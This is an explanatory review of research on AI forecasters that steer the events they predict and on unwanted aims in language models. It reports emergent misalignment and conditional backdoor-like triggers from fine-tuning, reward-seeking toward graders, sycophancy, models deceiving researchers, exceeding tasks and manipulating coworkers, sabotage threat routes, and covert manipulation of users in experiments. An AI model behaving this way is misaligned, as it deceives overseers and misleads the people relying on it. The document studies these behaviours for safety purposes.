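Oesterheld and colleagues consider a system that seeks fixed points safer than one that seeks the best score, because its forecasts are reliable and people could try to use it only for questions with a single, acceptable fixed point. They show that ordinary gradient training, which adjusts each forecast towards the outcome that followed it, tends towards fixed points under suitable conditions. Reinforcement methods that compare the total scores of different forecasts tend towards the best-scoring forecast instead. A search over training settings can also favour the best-scoring forecasts if it keeps whichever version scored best over a long period, even if each version used ordinary gradient training.

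Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists other ways a system might come to steer events. A model may learn to search possible forecasts for ones with high expected scores, or competition between companies may select models that do. A model trained only on historical data might also start to steer events once people use it where it detects that it can influence the outcome.

The size of the reward also affects what a system learns. In the bank example, announcing 0.5% instead of 2.1% reduces the expected loss by only about 0.0009. A system learning purely by trial and error would need tens of thousands of similar forecasts to distinguish that advantage from chance, although a system that could reason about depositors might find it immediately. Moving from 50% to either extreme reduces the expected loss by about 0.23, which would be detectable after a handful of forecasts. Trial and error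 would therefore favour predictable outcomes in general much more strongly than small misstatements.

### Scoring only answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove the incentive to steer events. After the oracle answers a question, a random draw occasionally "erases" the answer, which means that no person ever sees it. An automatic system keeps the hidden answer, waits for the event, and scores the oracle with a proper scoring rule. If the draw doesn't erase the answer, the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read it. In symbols,

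reward = I × S(answer, outcome)

where S is the score and I is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise. The oracle can't affect events through an answer that nobody reads, and it gains nothing from the effects of an answer that people do read. Its best strategy is to say what would happen if its answer stayed hidden.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* shows why this works with a graph whose arrows represent causes and whose special symbols mark the system's decision and its reward. For an ordinary question-answering system, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer proved correct. The paper proves that a system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to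 the reward, not counting arrows for information the system has no use for. The state of the world meets this condition, and the answer gives the system a way to influence it.

The counterfactual oracle breaks the chain in one of two places. If people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so no arrow leads to the reward. If nobody reads it, no arrow leads from the answer to the world. The graph shows only whether an incentive is possible. Measuring its strength requires something like the steepness of f.

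The price of this design is that people read an accurate forecast of a world they are not in. Suppose the bank would have a 10% chance of failing if no forecast came out (another invented figure). The counterfactual oracle says 10%, depositors find that fairly reassuring, and the true chance falls to 4.7%. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the published ones. (A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the oracle had no reason to make it.)

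When people ask for a warning, they may want a forecast of what would happen if nobody acted on it. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that someone who asks about future risks hopes to make the answer false by acting on it. For example, a regulator would rather hear that a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody steps in than hear a forecast that already includes the rescue.

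The method also limits people to questions whose answers the automatic system can check. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. If people hide one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions yield only 100 scored answers to learn from, and people must manage without the forecast in those 100 cases. They also can't ask a second oracle for the missing forecast, because the first might then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

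Holtman's own version wastes no answers, because people always see the oracle's reply. The oracle chooses that reply by planning for an imaginary world in which they see a blank screen instead. This is difficult because the oracle never observes people seeing a blank screen, so it must infer how they would behave from other evidence, such as occasions when they received an answer to an unrelated question.

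### Setting predictors against each other

Another approach is to ask what would happen under each action the reader might take. A forecast changes events by influencing what the reader does, so it has less effect on the outcome it predicts when it already specifies the reader's action. For example, a doctor could ask how likely a patient is to recover with treatment A and with treatment B, and then choose the better one.

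A predictor can also steer a reader's choice by understating how well one option works, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010. In their example, adapted here to medical treatments, A works 50% of the time and B works 25% of the time. The predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the doctor chooses A and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A works only 20% of the time, the doctor chooses B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's failure is easier to predict. The lie improves the score but halves the patient's chance of recovery. With a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the reader always picks the option that looks best.

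Hudson proved that adding a second predictor can solve the problem if each one's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Suppose the first predictor again gives A a 20% chance, while the second honestly says 50%. The doctor goes by the more favourable forecast for each treatment, so he chooses A. The second predictor's expected accuracy score is −0.69 and the first's is −0.92, so after the subtraction they receive about +0.22 and −0.22. If both had told the same lie, both would have received zero, and either could have gained by telling the truth. A predictor no longer gains by steering the doctor towards a more predictable treatment, because doing so raises its rival's accuracy score by the same amount.

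Hudson also proved that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those whose scores add up to a constant in this way give the guarantee, so developers are unlikely to get it by accident.

The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. Only the forecast for the chosen option affects the score, so forecasts for the rejected options may be less accurate. The options also need to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit without specifying a dish, so a predictor can still influence what the professor orders. The reader can handle a long list of options by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

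The method is much better suited to a doctor than to the bank. A regulator could ask how likely the bank is to fail with and without a government guarantee, but depositors might read those forecasts too, and nobody can list every way a million depositors might respond.

### Reporting a range

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to counterfactual questions because their premise is false once someone reads the answer. Heitzig accepts that an oracle influences people, since they consult it to decide how to act, but worries that there are often several forecasts that would each come true if the oracle gave them, and that a capable system could learn to exploit the choice among them.

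In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI proposal, a separate piece of code chooses the forecast using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring less predicted harm. In the bank example, this code would choose 2.1%. Heitzig instead removes the choice by having the oracle report a range according to a fixed rule.

The rule allows for readers who narrow the range down and act on only part of it. It requires a set containing exactly the true probabilities that such readers could bring about. If several sets qualify, the oracle reports the smallest, which the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees exists.

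The calculation is simpler if the answer must be an unbroken interval, a more alarming forecast never makes failure less likely, and readers never react more extremely to a range than they would to some single number within it. The range then runs between the probability of failure if the oracle gives no answer and the fixed point that people would reach by asking repeatedly. If the bank's chance of failure with no answer is 10%, asking repeatedly gives 4.7%, 2.6% and so on down to 2.1%, so the oracle reports "between 2.1% and 10%". If that chance were 60%, it would report "between 60% and 97.9%".

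This rule leaves out fixed points that repeated asking would never reach. Heitzig offers an even-handed version that includes them all, but for the bank it would report a range from 2.1% to 97.9%, which is too wide to be of much use. In Heitzig's own example, about a startup whose chance of success depends on the forecast, the even-handed answer is 10% to 90%. If the answer doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest one contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus some scattered points. The oracle must also estimate how people would react to many ranges that it never announces, and nobody can ever check those estimates against outcomes.

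For the bank, openly choosing the less harmful forecast seems better than refusing to choose, since hardly anyone benefits from a bank run. Heitzig's rule is more attractive for something like an election forecast, where people disagree about which outcome is better and have good reason to distrust whoever wrote the criteria for choosing.

### Evidence from trained systems

Hudson tested the zero-sum score on small neural networks that predicted the results of eight possible actions in an artificial world. The training deliberately rewarded the networks for influencing which action a simulated decision-maker took. With ordinary scoring, their forecasts became more accurate for the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum score, both kinds of accuracy improved and the decision-maker did better. When a network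 had already learned to influence the decision-maker's choice, the zero-sum score removed that behavior.

This shows that steering appears when training rewards it, but not that ordinary language models steer. Neither Hudson nor Armstrong and O'Rourke used a language model in their experiments, and the results of Oesterheld and colleagues come from proofs and numerical simulations. Language models begin training with a proper scoring rule, since the standard loss for predicting the next word is the logarithmic score. But they predict text that people have already written, so their predictions can't change it. The incentive to steer would be more likely to arise if developers later rewarded a model for the accuracy of forecasts that people had read and acted on.

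Experimenters could test a language model by asking it to forecast the same events twice, telling it once that the public will see its answer and once that nobody will. A difference alone would prove little, because an honest forecaster should also change its answer if readers' reactions affect the outcome. The experimenters would need to use events where they know f, as in the bank example, so that they could tell whether the model had moved to a fixed point or past it, to the false forecast that scores better.

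## Tests for unwanted aims in what models write

To tell an unwanted aim from an error, researchers change something that shouldn't affect an honest mistake, such as who a piece of code is for, and check whether the flaws change too. In some tests, they planted the aim themselves by training a model on bad examples. In others, they looked for tendencies that ordinary training had produced.

### Models trained on bad code

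In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, by training it further on a small set of examples. The set contained 6,000 requests for Python code with insecure answers, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not mention the flaws.

The researchers then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. In some answers, it praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment because the training examples contained no such answers.

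How often models gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions chosen afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-4o on the eight questions, 7.5% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.2% from a control model trained on secure code.

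Their results for individual questions are more informative about harm through readers. An AI judge scored each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. Training on insecure code lowered the average score by 32 points on a question about what the model would wish for and by 30 points on one about ruling the world. The average fell by 9 points when a user wanted to make money quickly and by 2 points when a user had had enough of her husband. So the effect was weakest on some of the questions most like requests for advice, whose answers a reader might act on.

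One of the original control models provides the best evidence that this was more than sloppiness. Betley and colleagues trained it on the same insecure answers, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. This model did not become broadly misaligned on the standard questions. If the first model had merely learned to write bad code, the second should have behaved the same way. Betley and colleagues suggested that only the first set of examples implies that the assistant has bad intentions.

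Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same pattern with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They trained copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each field. Both kinds of wrong answer made the models broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. The effect was slightly stronger with subtly wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

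They also found a pattern of activity inside the models that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers. This suggests that the misaligned answers share a common cause rather than being unrelated errors.

### How robust the effect is

Later work found higher rates of misaligned answers, but also many models that barely changed. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models answered 168 questions outside their training topics. Their answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two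 large Qwen models.

Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and only two became misaligned both times. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. Training on bad medical advice affected all 12, which is less surprising because many test questions were also about people's safety. The misalignment from insecure code usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training earlier would have avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the model's skill at the task.

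Some results also depend on details that have little to do with aims. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few good examples realigned a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that susceptibility varied greatly among eight open models, with the two newest the least affected. Two of the eight also lost more than five percentage points of capability, so some of their worse scores may reflect lost ability.

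The effect therefore seems real in several large models, although a single percentage for "language models" would mean little. In all of these experiments, the researchers introduced the bad behaviour themselves, and nobody acted on the answers outside the laboratory. Most readers would also reject a suggestion to rob a bank. Insecure code like that in the training set is more worrying from a text-only system, because it comes without a warning, may run without errors, and answers a request the user made.

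A developer is unlikely to train a model on 6,000 bad answers by accident. More realistic training gave weaker results. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, models became broadly misaligned only if they also became slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned.

### Misalignment that appears only in some conversations

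In real training data, a few bad examples would be mixed with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this with a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user in the prompt was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

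They found a larger effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. The researchers then added a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to format its answers as text inside a Python program. With this prompt, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code.

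A tester who asked only the standard questions would have approved both models. Users who ask for code are the most likely to trigger the second model, and they also tend to run the code they get.

The same experiments weaken the contrast between the two original training sets. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble requests for teaching material, the version of GPT-4.1 trained on "educational" insecure code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero, so the insecure answers still mattered, but giving a legitimate reason for them had partly hidden the problem. (GPT-4o showed almost no such effect, at 0.3%.)

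Further training on good examples greatly reduced the misalignment. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples removed it on their tests. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations, after which the Python instruction still brought out misaligned answers, but only 0.41% of the time. Even at that rate, a widely used model would produce many such answers.

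### DeepSeek's code for politically sensitive customers

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, looked for a similar pattern in a model that nobody had deliberately trained to write bad code. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, 50 programming tasks and varied a phrase describing who the code was for. It ran every task five times with each of 121 variations, giving 30,250 replies. An AI judge rated the security of the code, and was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 replies that a person had also rated.

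With no added description, 19% of the replies contained vulnerable code. When the system prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. None of these descriptions was relevant to the tasks.

The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each variation received 250 replies, so the comparison is between 68 vulnerable replies and about 48. If the replies were independent, chance would produce an increase that large about 1.4% of the time, so one or two of the 120 variations could be expected to show one even if the descriptions had no effect. The 19% baseline also mentioned neither Tibet nor an industrial control system, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The repeated appearance of subjects the Chinese government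 considers sensitive is more persuasive than any one percentage.

CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write payment code in PHP for a financial institution in Tibet. The model put secret values directly in the code and described it as following PayPal's best practices, but the code wasn't even valid PHP. For a Uyghur community website, the model built a working app with a sign-up form and an administrator's page that anyone could open without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated this second request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club produced milder flaws.

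The payment code would probably fail when the customer ran it. The community website is more dangerous because it appears to work, but a security scanner or an experienced colleague should find a missing login check quite easily. The flaws were more common for some customers, but CrowdStrike didn't show that DeepSeek-R1 chose flaws that reviewers would miss.

CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage anyone's code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose might have taught the model to associate certain groups with negative traits. Those associations could then have spread to its code, as in emergent misalignment. An unusual description may also simply distract the model. Comparing sensitive subjects with equally unusual but harmless ones would help distinguish these explanations.

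The refusals are clearer evidence that the model treated certain groups differently. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some cases it described the group as sensitive in its written reasoning, planned the whole program, and then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any external filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. But users can see a refusal and go elsewhere, while they may easily miss a missing login check in code they receive.

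If the effect is real, it arose in training without anyone planting it. Nobody deployed the code from the test, so its consequences for actual customers are unknown.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made GPT-4o noticeably more eager to please. Many members of the public read the updated model's answers. Besides flattering people, the answers validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

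OpenAI trained the update with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

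In this real case, people read the answers, their reactions became part of the reward, and the model learned to produce answers that got better reactions. Counterfactual oracles were designed to prevent people's reactions to an answer from affecting its reward.

OpenAI's review missed the problem partly because it relied on some of the same reactions. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. Flattery can make users rate an answer more highly, unlike an error such as a wrong dose, which gives them a reason to complain once they notice it.

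OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. It changed the system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version on April 28, a process that took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reported 500 million active users, so even a small change in the advice could have reached many people in those few days. OpenAI described what the model wrote, but not how many people followed its advice. Experiments on sycophantic advice give a better idea of how often people act on it.

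A text-only restriction would have prevented almost none of the harm OpenAI described, since it came from conversation. Readers might stop an unwanted aim, but the case shows they can also cause one to develop.

### Learning what the grader wants

The thumbs-up signal came from users, but much of the reward in training comes from a grader, usually a program or another model that scores the answers. A model could learn to do what the user wants, or whatever it believes the grader will reward. These two aims are hard to tell apart while the grader rewards good work.

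*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking by making a model believe that its grader and another authority want different things. A model may not believe a claim about its grader that appears only in its prompt, so the researchers trained it on invented news articles, academic papers and textbooks written as though the claim were true.

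They used two copies of each model. The first copy learned that graders reward one way of writing a loop in Python, while users or OpenAI's leaders prefer another. The second learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share using the first style in copy 1 − share using it in copy 2

Suppose that copy 1 uses the first style 70% of the time and copy 2 uses it 40% of the time (invented figures). The grader gap is then 30 percentage points. If the model only had a general tendency to use the first style, both copies would use it equally often and the gap would be zero. If its writing favored the users or leaders, the gap would be negative.

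The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late stages. The gap stayed small when the invented documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, so training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular.

Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task by any means.

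To check the method, the researchers used models whose tendencies they already knew. An open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward showed a gap of 86 points on the loop test. The same model without that training still showed a gap of 33 points, so the gap is a matter of degree.

The researchers planted the beliefs about the grader, but the tendency to follow them grew during reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the experiment used the answers, and the results can't be applied directly to the o3 that OpenAI released, because these versions of o3 hadn't received safety training.

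For a text-only system, the main danger is an answer written to look right to whoever checks it. A grader and a human reader both see only the finished text and may miss the same mistakes, so reward-seeking would lower the share of flaws that review catches. Reward-seeking also makes good test results less reassuring, since a model may be honest in a test only because it predicts that the test will reward honesty.

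### What developers report about their newest models

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, attributes the decision to internal tests in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and acted beyond the tasks it had been given.

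Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI planted the behaviour, so it presumably arose in training. OpenAI never released the model to the public. A text-only restriction would have prevented unauthorised use of apps, but not deceptive answers to researchers. The reports are much less precise than the experiments above and don't show how often the deception occurred or whether it fooled anyone.

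In February 2026, Anthropic assessed more directly what a model might do through outside organisations, in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report covers eight routes to catastrophic harm, including hidden weaknesses in code, sabotage of research at other AI developers, and sabotage of decisions within major governments. According to NDTV's summary, a model that wrote large amounts of critical code for governments or AI developers might insert security flaws and exploit them, or manipulate decisions. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible.

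In tests described in the report, Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when instructed to pursue one narrow objective single-mindedly, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). The testers' instruction didn't ask for deception, so this behavior falls somewhere between a planted aim and one that arose in training. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that by August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low.

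These ratings are the developer's judgements about harm that hasn't happened, and they cover models that can use tools. Restricting such a model to text would limit some routes to harm more than others. A model that can't run anything couldn't exploit a security flaw itself, but it could still write one into code that an engineer installs. The restriction would limit sabotage of government decisions least, because the briefings that officials ask for are already text.

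In a later set of test cases from Anthropic, some models steered a human coworker against the user's instructions, and others altered records or hid a code change. Of these actions, a text-only system could attempt only the first, because it requires nothing but messages. How well this works depends on whether the coworker goes along with it, which tests of the model alone can't measure.

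## Experiments on following AI advice and noticing when it is wrong

Some experiments measured adherence, the share of people who follow AI advice. Others tested whether people notice when the advice is wrong. In one trial, three-quarters of people said they had followed a chatbot's advice on a personal problem. In another, however, people found a chatbot very convincing but made much the same decisions as people who had received no advice.

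### Personal advice over several weeks

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. The researchers recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, who each talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while about one in nine, chosen at random, discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby.

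The hobby group's 59.5% makes the other group's 75.6% harder to interpret. The hobby chats did contain advice, about two suggestions for every five exchanges, and a suggestion to try a new board game is easy to follow. But Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may also say they followed advice because they think the researchers hope they did, or because they no longer remember exactly what the chatbot wrote. If a general readiness to say yes explains much of the 59.5%, it probably explains much of the 75.6% too. It can't easily explain the 16-point gap between the groups. But that gap only shows the effect of discussing a problem instead of a hobby, and the people who discussed problems also received more advice.

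Even perfectly honest answers wouldn't show how much influence the chatbot had. Someone who was going to start running anyway can truthfully report having followed advice to exercise. In Oberman's model, the advisor's influence is ε, the chance that a person does what it directs. If b is the share of people who would have done the recommended thing without any advice, then

adherence = ε + (1 − ε) × b

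The trial didn't measure b. If b were zero, adherence of 75.6% would mean an ε of 0.756, but if b were 60% (an invented figure), ε would be only 0.39.

The researchers also checked whether people were more careful when more depended on the advice. An AI grader rated the stakes of the main piece of advice in each conversation, based on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how long it would take. Over 60% of people given advice with high or very high stakes said they had followed it, and overall the stakes made no clear difference to whether people followed advice. The same was true in the hobby group, so "high stakes" can't always have meant a divorce or a new career. A long hobby project could have scored highly because the rating included time.

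The chatbot in the trial rarely gave potentially harmful advice. The researchers found it in 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and a filter replaced those messages before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. At that rate, about 9,600 people would see such advice in a million similar conversations. The trial can't show how many people would have acted on it.

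Giving the chatbot personal information about the participant raised reported adherence slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Repeated use may matter more. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants' sense of how competent, useful and close the AI was depended more on how long they had been using it than on whether it had personal information about them.

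### Decisions with money attached

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, observed a decision instead of asking about it weeks later. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked each one to decide how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity, if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Of the 572 people in the study, about a quarter served as advisors. The others discussed the decision with an AI chatbot or a human advisor, or decided without advice.

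Participants rated the AI's advice as more convincing than the human advisors' by about 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large difference. They also rated it as more rational and more trustworthy. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation, while the human advisors wrote about 65. But the average donation was £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 without advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

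The AI may still have had an effect. Based on the published test results, its true effect could plausibly be anything from lowering the average donation by about £10 to raising it by about £1. The average can also stay the same when some people give more and others give less. Five people changed their donation by more than £50 after talking to an advisor, and four of them lowered it.

Maier and colleagues also didn't instruct the AI to push for a particular amount. They only explained the decision to it and asked it to stay on topic. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.7, compared with £35.9 for the human advisors. When the researchers put the decision to the model outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, so in conversation it seems to have adapted to what people already wanted. Since the AI and the human advisors gave much the same advice, similar donations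 would be unsurprising whether or not people followed it.

A better way to measure influence is to randomly assign people different advice and compare their decisions. Choi, Kim and colleagues did this with 400 employees in South Korea who had workplace pensions (*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026). Each person divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products, saw an AI recommendation, and could then revise their choice. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from GPT-4 Turbo and half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o, without knowing which model had produced it. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won (a little over $20), depending on the simulated returns of the portfolio they chose.

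The researchers placed every portfolio on a scale where 0 is the cautious recommendation and 1 is the aggressive one. The advice moved the two groups' average final portfolios about 0.37 apart (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.43), or roughly 37% of the difference between the recommendations. After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants revised their portfolio. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, typically about halfway.

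The 0.37 can be read as an estimate of ε. If each person adopted the whole recommendation with probability ε and otherwise kept to their own plan, the advice would move the two groups' averages apart by ε. Most participants instead compromised between the two, but the effect on the average is the same. Unlike the adherence figure from the UK trial, this estimate doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and people who would have chosen a risky portfolio anyway don't inflate it, because random assignment spread them across both groups.

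Both models had received identical information about the products, but the aggressive portfolio had an expected annual return 3.1 percentage points higher than the cautious one, and its returns varied much more. Between 28% and 40% of such differences in risk and return carried over to people's final portfolios, but the balance between return and risk didn't measurably improve. A person could therefore end up with noticeably riskier savings because of which model they asked, even if neither model made an obvious mistake. The main reservation is that nobody's actual pension was at stake, so people may have been more willing to experiment.

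### Wrong answers and the role of feedback

Jones and colleagues, unlike the researchers in these trials, set out to give people wrong advice in their four experiments on reasoning puzzles. In the first three, students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible and allowed it to make false statements.

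The assistant built up a record of right or wrong answers over the first four discussions. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion and others never did.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
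|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant had right and felt sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant had right and felt sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

The percentages in the first two experiments overstate how much the AI's advice swayed people, because people who are unsure often change their minds anyway. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of participants in the first experiment would have switched by chance. The equivalent figure for the third experiment was about 3%. Participants in that experiment were on average 95% sure of their original answer, which was correct, and the assistant always argued for the wrong one, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

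Feedback protected people considerably from an assistant that was consistently wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

But feedback also made people more likely to accept the first wrong answer from an assistant that had been right until then. With feedback, 67% of participants accepted it, compared with 38% without. A model with an unwanted aim that was right on routine questions and wrong on an important one would therefore benefit from the trust it had earned. People don't always need to see a good record before they follow an assistant, though. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave feedback, 83% of people who disagreed with the assistant on the first question switched to its answer. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

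People did notice some false answers without help. In the second experiment, when participants felt sure of their answer to an early question and the assistant disagreed, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. But they rejected particular answers without concluding that the assistant was unreliable, and they were no more cautious by the fifth question.

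Even people who reached that conclusion often followed the assistant anyway. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average, but 61% still switched to its last answer. The lottery experiment found the reverse, with people rating the AI as very convincing but giving about as much as they would have without it. Ratings of an advisor are therefore a poor measure of how much it affects what people do.

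Participants were also bad at telling why the assistant was wrong. In the first experiment, those who used the always-wrong assistant rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7, although the researchers had instructed it to mislead them. Someone who mistakes deception for honest error may only check a few facts, when it would be safer to stop using the system.

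The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors who had the same instructions. Across all the discussions, participants ended up with GPT-5's assigned answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65% of the time. On the last question, the human advisors succeeded much less often when arguing for something false (33%) than for something true (65%). GPT-5 succeeded 63% and 78% of the time, respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to be worse than a model at making a good case for a wrong answer.

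These experiments probably overstate how easily people follow wrong advice in general. Participants earned nothing for being right, and the assistant always disagreed with them on the last question, which left plenty of room for change. Jones and colleagues note that similar studies usually find changes of about 5 to 15 percentage points, while theirs found shifts in confidence of up to 48 points. On the other hand, people rarely get such prompt feedback in ordinary life.

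### Advisors with a hidden aim

An advisor can steer people towards an expensive product as well as a wrong answer to a puzzle. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily expensive product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant. One assistant was meant to help. The other two were instructed to steer people covertly towards a harmful option, and one of those also had a list of established psychological tactics.

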